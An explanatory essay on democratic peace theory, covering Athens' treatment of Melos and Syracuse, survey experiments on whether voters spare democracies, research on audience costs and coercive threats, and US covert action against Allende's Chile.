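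In Thucydides' version, the Athenians refused to discuss justice, which they said mattered only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians offered to stay neutral, but the Athenians replied that their subjects would see an independent island as a sign of Athenian weakness. The Melians warned that an attack would turn every other neutral city against Athens, and said they trusted the gods and Sparta to help them. Sparta did not come, and Melos surrendered unconditionally the following winter, after some of its own people betrayed it. The Athenians killed the men they captured, enslaved the women and children, and later sent 500 settlers.

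Thucydides does not report a debate in Athens about the sentence. There may have been one, since Plutarch, writing about five centuries later, says that the politician Alcibiades supported the killing. Diodotus's arguments would have done little to help Melos, because Athens had no tribute from the island to lose and the Melians had refused to submit when they had the chance. Someone who wants rebels to surrender early can even argue for harsher treatment of those who hold out. The Melians surrendered unconditionally, so nobody had to wait for envoys.

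The vote on Mytilene did not create a rule against massacres. In 421 the Athenians killed the men of Scione, a rebel city in northern Greece, under a decree that Cleon had proposed two years earlier. No law protected the people of a defeated city, so the assembly could decide each case as it liked.

### Did ordinary people in the subject cities want Athenian rule?

In 1954 the historian G. E. M. de Ste. Croix argued that Diodotus had been largely right that the common people in other cities were friendly to Athens. Thucydides wrote that most Greeks hated the empire, but de Ste. Croix thought the events he recorded often showed otherwise. On Samos in 412 BC, the common people rose against the wealthy with help from Athenian crews, killed about 200 of them and exiled 400. On Chios that year, the leaders planning to revolt from Athens hid the plan from the people. The rich probably paid most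 of the tribute, and poor citizens may have preferred rule by distant Athens to rule by their own landowners.

Robinson (2001), in *Reading and Misreading the Ancient Evidence for Democratic Peace*, is more skeptical. Diodotus was pleading for mercy, so he had a reason to exaggerate, and Thucydides' account of the revolt does not show that the common people of Mytilene had opposed it. The orator Isocrates claimed that subject cities had paid tribute willingly to protect their democracies, but he did so in a patriotic speech more than half a century after the empire fell. Phrynichus, an Athenian commander, said in about 411 BC that the allies would rather be free under either an oligarchy or a democracy than be slaves under either. He too was trying to persuade, since he was arguing against a plan to win the allies over by ending democracy in Athens.

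The two views can be reconciled, because a poor Samian could prefer Athenian rule to rule by his own city's rich and still prefer independence to either. The uprising on Samos shows whom people supported when they had to choose between Athens and an oligarchy, but not what they would have chosen if their democracy could have survived without Athens.

Robinson lists cities where Athens installed or backed democracies, including Erythrai, Samos and probably Chalcis. Pseudo-Xenophon explained that supporting democracies helped Athens keep control, but also mentioned cases in which Athens had backed aristocrats. Mytilene's oligarchs kept their government and fleet until they revolted.

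### Counting wars between Greek cities

Bruce Russett and William Antholis tested whether the democratic peace held during the Peloponnesian War in a 1992 article, which Russett reprinted with additions in a book the next year. They classified 13 cities as clear democracies, 25 as less certain democracies, 32 as non-democracies and 65 as unknown, and counted which had fought each other. Pairs of clear democracies fought at a higher rate than pairs of non-democracies or mixed pairs. When Russett and Antholis included the less certain democracies, the rate for democratic pairs fell slightly below the others. They called the numbers inconclusive but thought the ancient texts showed the beginnings of a norm against war between democracies.

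Cities whose governments are unknown are a serious problem for any such count. The 135 cities form 9,045 pairs, but there is evidence about both governments in only 2,415 of them, or 27 percent, and nobody knows how the missing cities behaved. Russett and Antholis suggested that their sources had over-reported wars between democracies, and that democracies tended to be naval powers, which had more chances to fight. Robinson found no good reason to believe either claim. Argos, a democracy, fought only on land, while oligarchic Corinth and Sparta used fleets to project power far from home.

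Robinson also doubted that democrats showed each other much solidarity. When the common people of Epidamnus asked democratic Corcyra, their mother city, for help against exiled aristocrats, Corcyra refused and later fought the common people, while oligarchic Corinth helped them. In about 423 BC, democratic Syracuse helped the upper classes of Leontini drive out the common people.

Bachteler (1997), in *Explaining the Democratic Peace*, objected to using peace within the League as evidence for the theory. Bachteler thought the League's democracies rarely fought each other because Athens dominated them. Their democratic leaders could not survive internal unrest without Athenian support, so Athens could control the cities by installing such leaders. McDonald describes the same pattern in the American and Soviet spheres after 1945.

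A larger dataset does not support the democratic peace any better. Adamson and Koyama (2017), in *Democracy, Hegemony, and War*, studied battles between Greek city-states from 600 to 300 BC, treating each pair of cities in each 20-year period as one observation.

| Pair of cities | Observations | With a battle | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | 1,999 | 64 | 3.2% |
| Democracy and oligarchy | 3,175 | 79 | 2.5% |
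| Two oligarchies | 1,792 | 17 | 0.9% |
| Two tyrannies | 852 | 3 | 0.4% |

Adamson and Koyama write that pairs of one democracy and one oligarchy had the highest rate of battle, but by their own counts, pairs of democracies did. After controlling for distance and city size, they still found that pairs of democracies had more battles. The figures are rough, because a city that was democratic at any time in a 20-year period counts as a democracy throughout. Some of the 64 battles may therefore involve a city that was not a democracy when it fought. But this does not easily explain such a large difference from the modern record.

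### Was Syracuse a democracy?

The best-known war between Greek democracies began in 415 BC, when Athens sent a large fleet against Syracuse, the strongest city in Sicily. By 413 BC the Syracusans and their allies had destroyed the whole force. In his 1998 book *Never at War*, the historian Spencer Weart claimed there was no unambiguous case of Greek democracies fighting each other. He argued that Syracuse had a mixed government in which an elite kept real control. His main evidence was Aristotle's remark that Syracuse changed "from polity to democracy" after beating Athens.

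Thucydides, who lived through the war, called Syracuse a democracy like Athens. Robinson saw no reason to prefer Aristotle, who wrote in the following century and said elsewhere that Syracuse became a democracy when its tyranny fell in the 460s. Aristotle also sometimes used "polity" for a responsible form of popular rule, so when he described Syracuse changing from a polity to a democracy, he may have meant only that a good democracy became a worse one. Other sources describe a mass assembly that made policy and elected and punished generals. *Response to Spencer Weart* (Robinson, 2001) also cites a speech in Thucydides in which the Syracusan politician Athenagoras defends the city's democracy by name against young aristocrats.

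Weart (2001), in *Remarks on the Ancient Evidence for Democratic Peace*, conceded that most of the evidence indicates that Syracuse was a well-established democracy. He now argued that the Athenian assembly may not have seen it as one, and that only the perception of another state as a democracy prevents war. Bachteler had also argued that Athens could not have regarded Syracuse as a stable democracy, because of its internal violence. Alcibiades' speech in favor of the expedition, in which he described the Sicilian cities as mixed crowds that readily changed their governments, gives this view some support.

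Robinson replied that Thucydides was an Athenian, that Athens had followed Sicilian politics for years, and that its recorded motives were an alliance, kinship with Leontini and a desire for conquest. Thucydides could have learned about Syracuse later, in exile, so his knowledge does not prove what the assembly believed. The speeches against the expedition are better evidence. The general Nicias, who tried hard to stop it, warned the assembly about oligarchic Sparta and said the Sicilian cities were free and would not welcome Athenian rule, but he never argued that Athens should spare a fellow democracy. If Athenians had been reluctant to attack democracies, he would have had good reason to make that argument.

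Even leaving aside Athens's war with Syracuse, Weart would have to explain other wars in Sicily. Acragas and Syracuse fought in about 445 BC, when both were probably democracies. The main alternative view is that the Sicilian cities were moderate oligarchies, but Weart also claimed that oligarchies kept peace with each other.

### How far the Athenian case applies to modern states

Athens had at most about 50,000 adult male citizens. Women, slaves and resident foreigners could not vote, so Athens would fail Ray's test for a democracy. Robinson answers that nearly every ancient society had slaves and excluded women, and that the same objection would disqualify most democracies before the twentieth century. That is a fair defense of calling Athens a democracy, but these exclusions could still have affected its decisions about war. Women's votes might have made the assembly more cautious, as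 Barnhart and colleagues' findings suggest, and a city accustomed to slavery could sell a defeated population without changing any of its own laws.

Athens's direct democracy also lacked some of the restraints that modern governments face. Levy (1994), in *The Democratic Peace Hypothesis*, summarizes Russett's conclusion that Greek institutions did little to restrain cities from war and that norms against it were only partly developed. Athens had no separate legislature or independent judges to delay a vote, and its jurors were the same citizens who sat in the assembly. According to *Democracy and War in Ancient Athens and Today*, politicians competing for the approval of ordinary citizens encouraged a culture that favored war, while open debate reduced the risks. Debate worked less well before the Sicilian expedition, when, according to Thucydides, opponents kept quiet for fear of seeming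 unpatriotic.

Many of the Athenians who voted for the Sicilian expedition sailed with it, yet they showed little of the caution Kant expected. Thucydides says they expected immediate wages and a larger empire that would pay them for ever. Their decision fits the pB − C rule, but they badly misjudged both the gains and the costs. They judged the costs of attacking Melos correctly, and the rule did not protect the Melians.

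Modern democracies have courts, treaties and laws of war that give foreigners some rights, so Athens is a better guide to what voters may do without such protections than to what a modern democracy will do. The closest modern parallel is colonial rule, under which voters at home also governed people who had no vote. Athens did offer full citizenship to one allied people, the Samians, but not until 405 BC, when it had already lost its fleet and most of its empire.

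## Do voters oppose attacking democracies more than autocracies?

Unlike ancient Athenians, modern voters rarely decide on a war themselves, but researchers can ask which wars they would support. It is hard to tell from polls about real wars whether the target's form of government affects their support, because a country like Iraq in 2003 differed from any democracy in many other ways.

A survey experiment avoids this problem. Everyone reads about an imaginary crisis, but researchers vary a few details. Half the respondents might read that the foreign country is a democracy, and half that it is not. Because the versions are assigned at random, the two groups should be alike in age, party and general dislike of war. If their answers clearly differ, the changed details are the likely reason.

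### The nuclear-weapons experiment

The political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks published the best-known of these experiments in 2013, having surveyed British and American adults in 2010. Respondents read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and had refused all requests to stop. In the American version, its conventional forces were half as strong as those of the United States. Tomz and Weeks varied whether the country was a democracy, an American ally and a major trading partner, then asked whether the United States should attack its nuclear sites.

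About half of the Americans favored attacking the autocracy and about four in ten favored attacking the democracy, a difference of 11.4 percentage points (confidence interval 5.9 to 17.0). In Britain, about a third favored attacking the autocracy and about a fifth favored attacking the democracy, a difference of 13 points. About 1,000 of the Americans later answered again with the form of government switched, and the difference was almost the same.

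An alliance also reduced support for a strike, but perhaps by less than democracy did. *Separate but Unequal* (Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy 2024) reanalyzed the American data. The estimates in its supplementary material imply that democracy cut the odds of supporting a strike by 37 percent and an alliance cut them by 25 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

Tomz and Weeks also asked people what they expected from an attack and whether it would be morally wrong. People were less likely to support attacking a democracy mainly because they saw it as less threatening and thought attacking it was more wrong. The losses they expected from the attack, and how likely they thought it was to fail, explained little of the difference.

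This result fits the liberal account better than the selectorate model, in which democracies are dangerous opponents because they fight harder. Voters do not seem to reason that way, although their leaders still might. The evidence that voters are less willing to attack a democracy is stronger than the evidence about why, because Tomz and Weeks randomly assigned the target's form of government but not people's beliefs about threat or morality. Someone who already disliked the idea of an attack may have called it immoral for that reason.

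### Religion and human rights

Johns and Davies (2012), in *Democratic Peace or Clash of Civilizations?*, varied an imaginary country's religion as well as its government. The country had about 20 million people, was mainly Christian or mainly Muslim, and had either an elected president or an unelected dictator. The British government accused it of developing nuclear weapons to use against its neighbors. Britons and Americans were both somewhat more willing to attack dictatorships than democracies, and Muslim countries than Christian ones. In the British data that Rathbun and colleagues reanalyzed, describing the country as a democracy lowered support for an attack by 6.3 points, about half the drop that Tomz and Weeks found.

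Respondents knew how the country was governed, so they were not just assuming that a Muslim country must be a dictatorship. Only Christians were more willing to attack the country if it was Muslim in the United States, but in Britain nonbelievers were too.

Some of the British respondents also read that the air strikes would kill around 3,000 civilians. In Rathbun and colleagues' reanalysis, this information lowered support by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 6, which was within the margin of error. Moral concern may protect a country's civilians less than Tomz and Weeks's findings suggest.

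In 2020 Tomz and Weeks reported that people were also more willing to attack countries that violated human rights. *We only care what you do not who you are* repeated the test with 4,002 American adults in 2023. The target was always a democracy developing nuclear weapons, but some respondents read that it imprisoned or tortured citizens for their beliefs. The table shows the share who supported an attack.

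| | Respects human rights | Violates human rights |
|---|---|---|
| Not an American ally | 38% | 47% |
| American ally | 34% | 46% |

The researchers had expected Americans to excuse abuses by an ally, but found no sign that they did. In the 2023 survey, support for attacking an elected government that tortured people was nearly as high as support for attacking the autocracy had been in 2010, though the two surveys used different samples. Voters therefore seem to care how a government treats its people as well as how it came to power. They might also be less willing to attack a country like Rawls's Kazanistan, which respects basic rights without holding elections, but the 2023 survey did not include such a country.

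### Do people picture democracies as white countries?

Random assignment makes the groups of respondents alike, but calling a country a democracy can still change what they believe about more than its form of government. In 2018 Allan Dafoe and two colleagues repeated the nuclear-weapons experiment and asked people to guess what else was true of the country. Those who had read about a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, Christian, mostly white, an American ally and a major trading partner.

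Rathbun and colleagues argued that race explains much of the apparent preference for democracies. They ran two surveys of American adults in 2022, with 1,626 and 2,659 respondents. Some respondents read nothing about the country's racial makeup, while others read that its population was mostly white or mostly nonwhite. The table shows how much support for a strike changed when the country was a democracy, in points on the surveys' response scale.

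| What respondents read about race | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.31 | −0.56 |
| Mostly white | −0.31 | Not tested |
| Mostly nonwhite | −0.19 | −0.31 |

Rathbun and colleagues reasoned that people already assume a democracy is white. If so, telling them that the country is white should change nothing, while telling them that it is nonwhite should weaken democracy's effect. The estimates follow that pattern, and in the second survey the effect was 45 percent smaller for nonwhite countries.

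In *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, Tomz and Weeks (2025) defended their original finding using the same data. If people assume that democracies are white and autocracies are not, describing both as white should shrink democracy's effect by removing the racial difference between them, but the effect stayed at −0.31. The reductions in the effect for nonwhite countries were not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, although the one in the second survey came close.

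Tomz and Weeks divide democracy's effect into two parts:

total effect = αβ + γ,

where α is how much the word "democracy" makes people think a country is white, β is how much that belief changes support for an attack, and γ is everything else. In Dafoe's survey, 16 percent of people thought it likely that the democracy was mostly white, against 6 percent for the autocracy, so α is roughly 0.10. Support for a strike in Rathbun and colleagues' first survey was about 0.16 points lower for white countries, so β is about −0.16. Race would then account for 0.10 × −0.16 = −0.016 of the total of −0.31, or about 5 percent. At the edge of β's margin of error, the share rises to 12 percent. Even if everyone pictured democracies as white and autocracies as nonwhite, which would make α equal to 1, the estimated β would explain only about half of the effect.

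This calculation combines two surveys, and people may have racial assumptions they do not admit to or notice. Rathbun and colleagues' main argument is that an average can also hide differences between groups. They divided respondents by ethnocentrism, the belief that one's own culture is superior. In the first survey, democracy's effect was −0.52 in the more ethnocentric half and −0.09 in the other half. Describing the country as nonwhite eliminated the effect in the more ethnocentric half. In the second survey, both halves preferred to spare democracies, by 0.72 and 0.40 points. The published margins of error imply that gaps this large between the halves would arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

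The reanalyses of earlier experiments gave similar but uneven results. In the 2010 American data, the most ethnocentric respondents were 18 points more likely to support striking an autocracy than a democracy, while the least ethnocentric made no distinction. In Johns and Davies's British data, the preference for sparing democracies also grew with ethnocentrism. But when Rathbun and colleagues split the British sample in half, the estimated effect was larger in the less ethnocentric half (−0.88 against −0.40), and neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

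The American measure of ethnocentrism used questions about immigration and affirmative action. Answers to these questions also depend on party, so the pattern may partly reflect political differences. In the 2022 data, Tomz and Weeks tried a measure based on attitudes to ethnic groups instead of cultures, and the pattern disappeared.

Both teams also looked for racial associations in ordinary English, using a model that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts. Rathbun and colleagues found words about democracy much closer to "white" and "western" than to "non-white" and "non-western". Tomz and Weeks replaced those terms with the United States government's racial categories and found democracy closer to the Black and Hispanic terms than to the white ones. In *Racialization of the democratic peace in foundational embedding models*, Kim (2026) criticized the original method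 but used newer models and reached the same conclusion as Rathbun and colleagues. An association between words is weak evidence about whom people would attack, so the experiments deserve more weight.

Together, the experiments suggest that race is not the main reason Americans prefer to spare democracies, but that nonwhite democracies may benefit less from this preference. This gives the imperial view limited support. Race may matter more when people decide whom to help. *More Equal than Others*, a 2026 preprint, used AI-generated images to vary the race of an invaded country's people. White Americans gave less support to countries with Arab or Asian majorities, but not to those with Black majorities. In a second experiment, respondents generally supported the invaded country, but a difference of race or religion weakened or sometimes eliminated that support.

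### Voters and subjects outside the West

In 2024 a team that included Weeks published replications from seven democracies, among them Brazil, India, Israel, Japan and Nigeria. Tomz and Weeks cite this work among the studies that have consistently found people more reluctant to attack democracies than autocracies. A preference for their own race would not easily explain that reluctance among respondents in India or Nigeria, though they might still associate democracy with wealth or powerful allies.

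In 2018, Mark Bell and Kai Quek found that people in China were also more reluctant to attack democracies than autocracies. China is not a democracy, so loyalty to a fellow democracy cannot explain their answers. They may see elected governments as less dangerous. If people everywhere share this reluctance, public opinion can explain the peace between democracies only if elected leaders heed it more than autocrats do.

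### How many people would attack an autocracy?

About half of the Americans in the 2010 survey supported a strike on an autocracy that had not attacked anyone. Most of that support did not depend on the country's regime, since about four in ten would have attacked a democracy too. Among the Americans who had answered twice, Rathbun and colleagues estimated that between about a tenth and under a third, depending on their ethnocentrism, would strike the autocracy but not the democracy.

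A small shift can still matter politically if it turns a majority into a minority. In Britain, though, most people opposed attacking even the autocracy. Voters' general reluctance to start a war may therefore protect a weak autocracy more than being democratic protects a democracy.

The scenario also describes an unusually threatening country. Few weak states are six months from a nuclear bomb, and voters might be much less willing to support attacking a plainly harmless autocracy. If Tomz and Weeks are right about threat and morality, such a state can protect itself by appearing peaceful and treating its people well, though it has little control over how a foreign government describes it.

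### From survey answers to policy

Respondents in these experiments risk nothing by supporting a war. The American respondents also read that an attack could stop the country from making any nuclear weapons, which real governments cannot promise. That probably raised support for attacking both democracies and autocracies. It did not necessarily change the difference between them, but it makes the level of support a poor predictor of what people would accept in a real crisis.

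Respondents in the experiments are also told as fact that the country is a democracy and will stay one. In a real crisis, politicians may disagree about that, as Federalists and Republicans did about France in 1798.

Some evidence suggests that leaders respond to public opinion. Tomz, Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo reported in 2020 that Israeli legislators were more willing to use force in a hypothetical crisis when they read that the public supported it. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found that British members of parliament also responded to information about public opinion. But these legislators were answering surveys too, and a president can act before public opinion has formed.

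Public opinion restrains leaders less when voters do not know about the use of force, as in covert operations, and perhaps also when machines do the fighting and few soldiers are at risk.

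## Do democracies' threats work against weaker states?

Public opinion can also affect how the opposing government acts in a crisis, because that government may consider whether an elected leader could withdraw a threat without losing public support. A government can often get what it wants without fighting if others believe its threats. Some political scientists think elected leaders make more believable threats than dictators do. That would help explain how democracies avoid wars with each other, and it would also make them better at coercing non-democracies.

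### How a public threat can bind a leader

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modeled a crisis as a contest in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down after a public threat incurs an audience cost, the domestic penalty for failing to carry it out. This cost grows as the confrontation goes on.

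Suppose a leader values war at −2 and would therefore rather drop a dispute than fight. If retreating after a public threat is worth −1, the leader still prefers to retreat, and the threat is a bluff. If retreating is worth −3, the leader prefers to fight. An opponent that knows this will believe the threat, and will give way if it would rather lose the dispute than fight a war. The opponent can also learn from the threat itself, because a leader unwilling to fight or to accept the loss from retreating would have kept quiet.

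Fearon expected these costs to be higher in democracies because voters can remove a leader who embarrasses the country. Two elected governments could then learn which cared more about a dispute and settle it without fighting. In a dispute between a democracy and a non-democracy, only the democracy could easily make its intentions credible. It would have more reason to escalate, and Fearon expected a greater chance of war.

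The theory implies that a democracy could bully a dictatorship by publicly committing itself to fight over something it would otherwise let go, as Snyder and Borghard (2011) point out in *The Cost of Empty Threats*.

Kenneth Schultz gave a different reason for believing democracies' threats. Opposition parties want to win office, so they have reason to attack a threat that they expect to fail or to be unpopular. A foreign government can therefore infer from their support that the country is probably willing to fight, while their opposition gives it grounds to hold out. Schultz's argument does not depend on voters caring whether leaders carry out their threats, and it implies that open politics can weaken a democracy's threats as well as strengthen them.

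### What the record of threats shows

Early studies supported these ideas. Partell and Palmer, in *Audience costs and interstate crises*, tested Fearon's model on militarized disputes and found that leaders who faced stronger domestic audiences were more likely to prevail. Schultz found that states were less likely to respond with force when a democracy had started the dispute. Potter and Baum, using data covering 35 years, found that the advantage depended on both a strong opposition and media that reached most voters. Without both, the public might never hear that its leader had bluffed.

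Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, reexamined the datasets behind this research and found few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind, because many militarized disputes involve no demand. The measures of success were also poor, because a government that does not respond with force may have ignored the demand rather than given in to it.

They therefore used a new dataset, which *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) describes in detail. The dataset contains 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material, such as who held a piece of territory, and threatened force if it refused. It excludes warnings meant to preserve the status quo and threats made during a war. A threat counts as successful only if the target met the demand in full.

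| Cases | Number | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Threat by a democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
| Threat by any other state | 145 | 42.1% |
| Threatening state spent more on its military | 163 | 36.2% |
| Threatening state did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the threatening state had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Threatening state displayed force | 162 | 50.0% |
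| No display of force | 48 | 12.5% |

Democracies did no better than other states in a simple comparison, and Downes and Sechser reached the same conclusion in their fuller analysis. The simple comparison includes only 65 democratic cases, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 12 points in the democracies' favor to about 16 points against them. Democracies could therefore have a modest advantage, but not a very large one.

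Troop movements seem to have mattered more than who made the threat. Governments that mobilized or held maneuvers succeeded four times as often as those that did not, although they may also have cared most about the issue.

In the same data, democracies made 88 of the 242 threats, or 36 percent, counting each threatening state separately, while they made up about 32 percent of all states in the period. They aimed 68 of the 88 threats at non-democracies. The dataset begins in 1918 and covers only threats between states, so it leaves out most of the ultimatums that colonial powers gave to the peoples they conquered.

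### Do voters punish a bluff?

Democracies may lack the expected advantage because leaders rarely bind themselves in the way the theory requires. They prefer vague warnings of "grave consequences", which leave them free to back down. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises that found no case in which a leader became committed to fighting just by making a threat. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums had almost always decided to fight already.

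The Suez crisis of 1956 was an exception, and Snyder and Borghard chose it because it should have been an easy case for Fearon's theory. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalized the Suez Canal in July. On October 30, Britain and France gave Egypt twelve hours to pull its forces back from the canal and let theirs in. When Nasser refused, they bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, then stopped on November 6 with most of the canal still in Egyptian hands.

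British voters did not punish Prime Minister Anthony Eden for this retreat. In September, 49 percent had opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum backed by troops and 34 percent supported it. A few days after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how Eden had handled the crisis. Eden resigned in January, mainly because of ill health, and the Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. The opposition Labour Party attacked the government for using force, not for halting the operation before it was complete.

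Nasser does not seem to have thought about audience costs either. According to an adviser, he gave up a plan to go into hiding and lead a guerrilla war after watching film of a huge antiwar rally in London. That fits Schultz's argument, since public opposition made the British threat less believable.

The threat that did work at Suez came from the United States, which told Britain to stop or lose access to dollars and credit while the pound was already under pressure. Britain, the weaker democracy, gave in within days. Sechser's data exclude this case because the United States did not threaten force.

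In other crises, voters wanted a hard line before their leaders took one. During the Fashoda crisis, Britain's prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published diplomatic letters that seemed to make it harder for him to back down, but the public and several of his ministers were already demanding that France leave. Jimmy Carter lost support after failing to free the American hostages in Iran, but most Americans had wanted stronger action months before he threatened force. Both cases suggest that leaders worry more about voters who dislike their policy than about voters who dislike inconsistency.

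Defenders of the theory reply that voters would punish leaders who back down, but seldom have to because sensible leaders avoid threats they might have to withdraw. There is some experimental support for the claim that voters punish empty threats. In 2007 Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved of a fictional president who made one, even after Tomz accounted for their views on the policy. But Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that the penalty was much smaller when the president could cite new information to justify backing down, which real presidents can usually do.

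Autocrats may also have an audience to worry about. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that generals or party officials can punish a dictator for backing down, if they can act together and foreigners can see that they might. Most autocracies meet these conditions. The main exceptions are regimes in which one person controls the careers and safety of everyone who could object. If Weeks is right, democracies have no special advantage over a one-party state or a military junta. Sechser's figures are consistent with this, since autocracies' threats succeeded 42.3 percent of the time.

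Foreign observers may even see democracies as less determined. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, showed people descriptions of countries in a dispute, varied many features at random, and asked which was more likely to stand firm. Respondents behaved like "intuitive deterrence theorists", looking mostly at military strength, what each side had at stake, the signals it had sent and what it had done before. Other things equal, they judged democracies less resolved than autocracies, as did a group of experienced decision makers. Because the countries were imaginary, these answers are only indirect evidence of what a threatened dictator would think.

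### Why weak states refuse

These doubts about voters should matter little when the target is weak. By the pB − C rule, a strong state may gain from fighting a weak one, so its threat should be believable even if its leader would face no penalty for backing down. Yet states that outspent their targets got full compliance in only 36 percent of cases, and states with a nuclear monopoly over their opponent did even worse.

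This does not mean that military weakness helps a government coerce others. Strong states probably ask for more, and their weaker neighbors may give in to many demands before anyone makes an explicit threat, so the recorded cases are the hard ones. Even so, many weak states defied threats they had every reason to believe.

Several motives could explain this. A ruler gains little by obeying a foreign power's order to leave office, and about one case in nine involved a demand to change a state's leaders or regime. A weak state might also hope for help from allies, as Melos did from Sparta. Or it might expect a democracy to give up after a few setbacks because the issue matters less to the democracy.

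Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argued that weak states are afraid of what will follow if they yield. By giving in once, a government shows that it can be pushed, and it may face another demand. Let D be the loss from meeting one demand, n the number of similar demands the government expects later, S any compensation it receives, and W its expected loss from war. It yields if

D(1 + n) − S < W.

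Suppose D is 2 and W is 5. A government that expects no further demands yields, because 2 is less than 5. One that expects two more refuses, because it would lose 6 by yielding and 5 by refusing. The stronger state could still avoid a war by offering compensation worth 1.5, which would reduce the loss from yielding to 4.5. But if it thinks the weaker state expects only one more demand, it will put that loss at 4, assume the weaker state is about to yield, and offer nothing.

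Sechser thinks strong states are especially likely to underestimate how much their own strength frightens the target, so they offer too little or ask for too much. They also have less reason to be careful, because a war caused by a wrong guess would hurt them less.

His example is Finland in 1939. The Soviet Union wanted Finland to move the border farther from Leningrad and lease it a naval base, and offered a larger but much less valuable area in return. Finnish leaders feared that more demands would follow, so they refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. Finland lost about a tenth of its territory but remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next year. Because the Soviet Union was a dictatorship, the case illustrates how weak states reason but does not show how often they have the same fear of democracies.

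### The promise that has to come with a threat

A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will make it safer. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that successful coercion needs a credible promise of restraint as well as a credible threat, and that greater power makes the threat more believable but the promise less so. Suppose a target is 60 percent sure a state will attack if it refuses, and 80 percent sure the state will leave it alone if it complies. If these beliefs are independent, the chance that both are true is 48 percent. If the state becomes stronger and the figures change to 95 and 40 percent, the chance falls to 38 percent. Anything that reduces what the stronger side would lose by going to war, as autonomous weapons might, could have the same effect.

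Libya is the case other governments are most likely to remember. Muammar Gaddafi agreed in 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs after talks with the United States and Britain. In 2011 both countries joined an air campaign that helped rebels overthrow him. They said they were protecting civilians from Gaddafi's forces, and his disarmament had not entitled him to attack his own people. But North Korea cited Libya as proof that disarming had been a mistake.

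Democracy could make promises of restraint either more or less credible. A legislature can ratify a treaty and the opposition can endorse it, which gives the target some assurance about the next government too. But a new government can also withdraw from a treaty its predecessor signed. Voters can enforce the promise only if they object when a leader breaks it. According to Doyle, liberals doubt that a dictatorship has a right to independence, so a leader might lose little support at home for breaking a promise to one. A reputation for restraint would help, but a state can build one only by repeatedly leaving alone countries that it could have coerced.

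A weak state that fears further demands may still give in. Sechser argues that the more powerful its opponent is, the more demands the weak state expects, but the more it also expects to lose in a war. Suppose everything a weak state could ever concede is worth 10 to it, and in a hopeless war it would lose all of that plus 2 in deaths and destruction. Then no series of demands can be worse than fighting, and a government that cares only about these losses should give in every time, even though it could gradually lose its independence.

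## Why democracies overthrow foreign governments, and what follows

A strong state can try to replace a weaker government that resists its threats or that it does not trust to keep giving in. When democracies have done this to elected governments, they have usually acted in secret, by paying opposition groups, spreading propaganda or encouraging a coup. *Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force* (Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo, 2023) lists eight democracies whose governments the United States tried to overthrow during the Cold War, with six successes (Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, British Guiana, Brazil and Chile) and two failures (Indonesia and Syria). Some of these countries were doubtful democracies, but Chile was not, and the United States has since declassified many of its records on the case.

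### What the United States did in Chile

In September 1970 Salvador Allende, a socialist, finished first in Chile's presidential election with 36.2 percent of the vote, about 39,000 votes ahead of the conservative Jorge Alessandri, according to *When Democracy Breaks*. Because nobody had a majority, the Chilean Congress had to choose between the two, and by tradition it chose the one with more votes.

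American officials feared that Allende would move Chile toward Cuban-style socialism and into the Soviet camp. He also planned to nationalize copper mines in which American companies had large stakes. In a memorandum that November, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, accepted that Allende had won legally and warned President Nixon that a successful elected Marxist government could encourage similar movements elsewhere, especially in Italy.

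On September 15, Nixon ordered the CIA to keep Allende from taking office. Schlotterbeck's *Chile* describes the two parts of the plan. Track I called for the Chilean Congress to pick Alessandri, who would then call a new election that the outgoing president, Eduardo Frei, could win. Frei's party, the Christian Democrats, refused to break with tradition. Track II was a military coup, which Nixon hid even from the State Department.

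The main obstacle to a coup was the army's commander, General René Schneider, who thought soldiers should stay out of politics. The CIA encouraged two groups of officers who planned to kidnap him. It gave one of the leaders $50,000 and sent six submachine guns to Santiago in a diplomatic pouch. On October 22 the kidnappers shot Schneider, who died three days later. The killing outraged Chileans, the coup did not happen, and Allende took office on November 3.

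Historians and former officials still argue about the CIA's role in Chile's 1973 coup. Foreign Affairs' *Showdown in Santiago* (2014) is an exchange between Peter Kornbluh, who runs a project to declassify the American records, and Jack Devine, a CIA officer in Santiago at the time. They agree that the United States did not take part directly in the coup of September 11, which ended Allende's government and began almost 17 years of dictatorship under General Augusto Pinochet. They also agree that the CIA's work contributed to Allende's fall, but they disagree about what the CIA was trying to do and how much difference it made.

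The documents count against Devine's claim that the aim after 1970 was to keep opposition parties and newspapers alive until they could beat Allende's side in the 1976 election. The State Department proposed such a policy, but Kissinger persuaded Nixon to reject it. In his notes for a meeting on November 6, 1970, Kissinger called for adding to Allende's problems and, if possible, creating conditions for his overthrow. The secretaries of state and defense agreed that they wanted to bring Allende down. The CIA then expanded its contacts in the Chilean military, worked to split Allende's coalition, and secretly gave $2 million to *El Mercurio*, the country's leading newspaper. Devine arrived in August 1971, so he may have believed in a more limited aim than the one his superiors had set.

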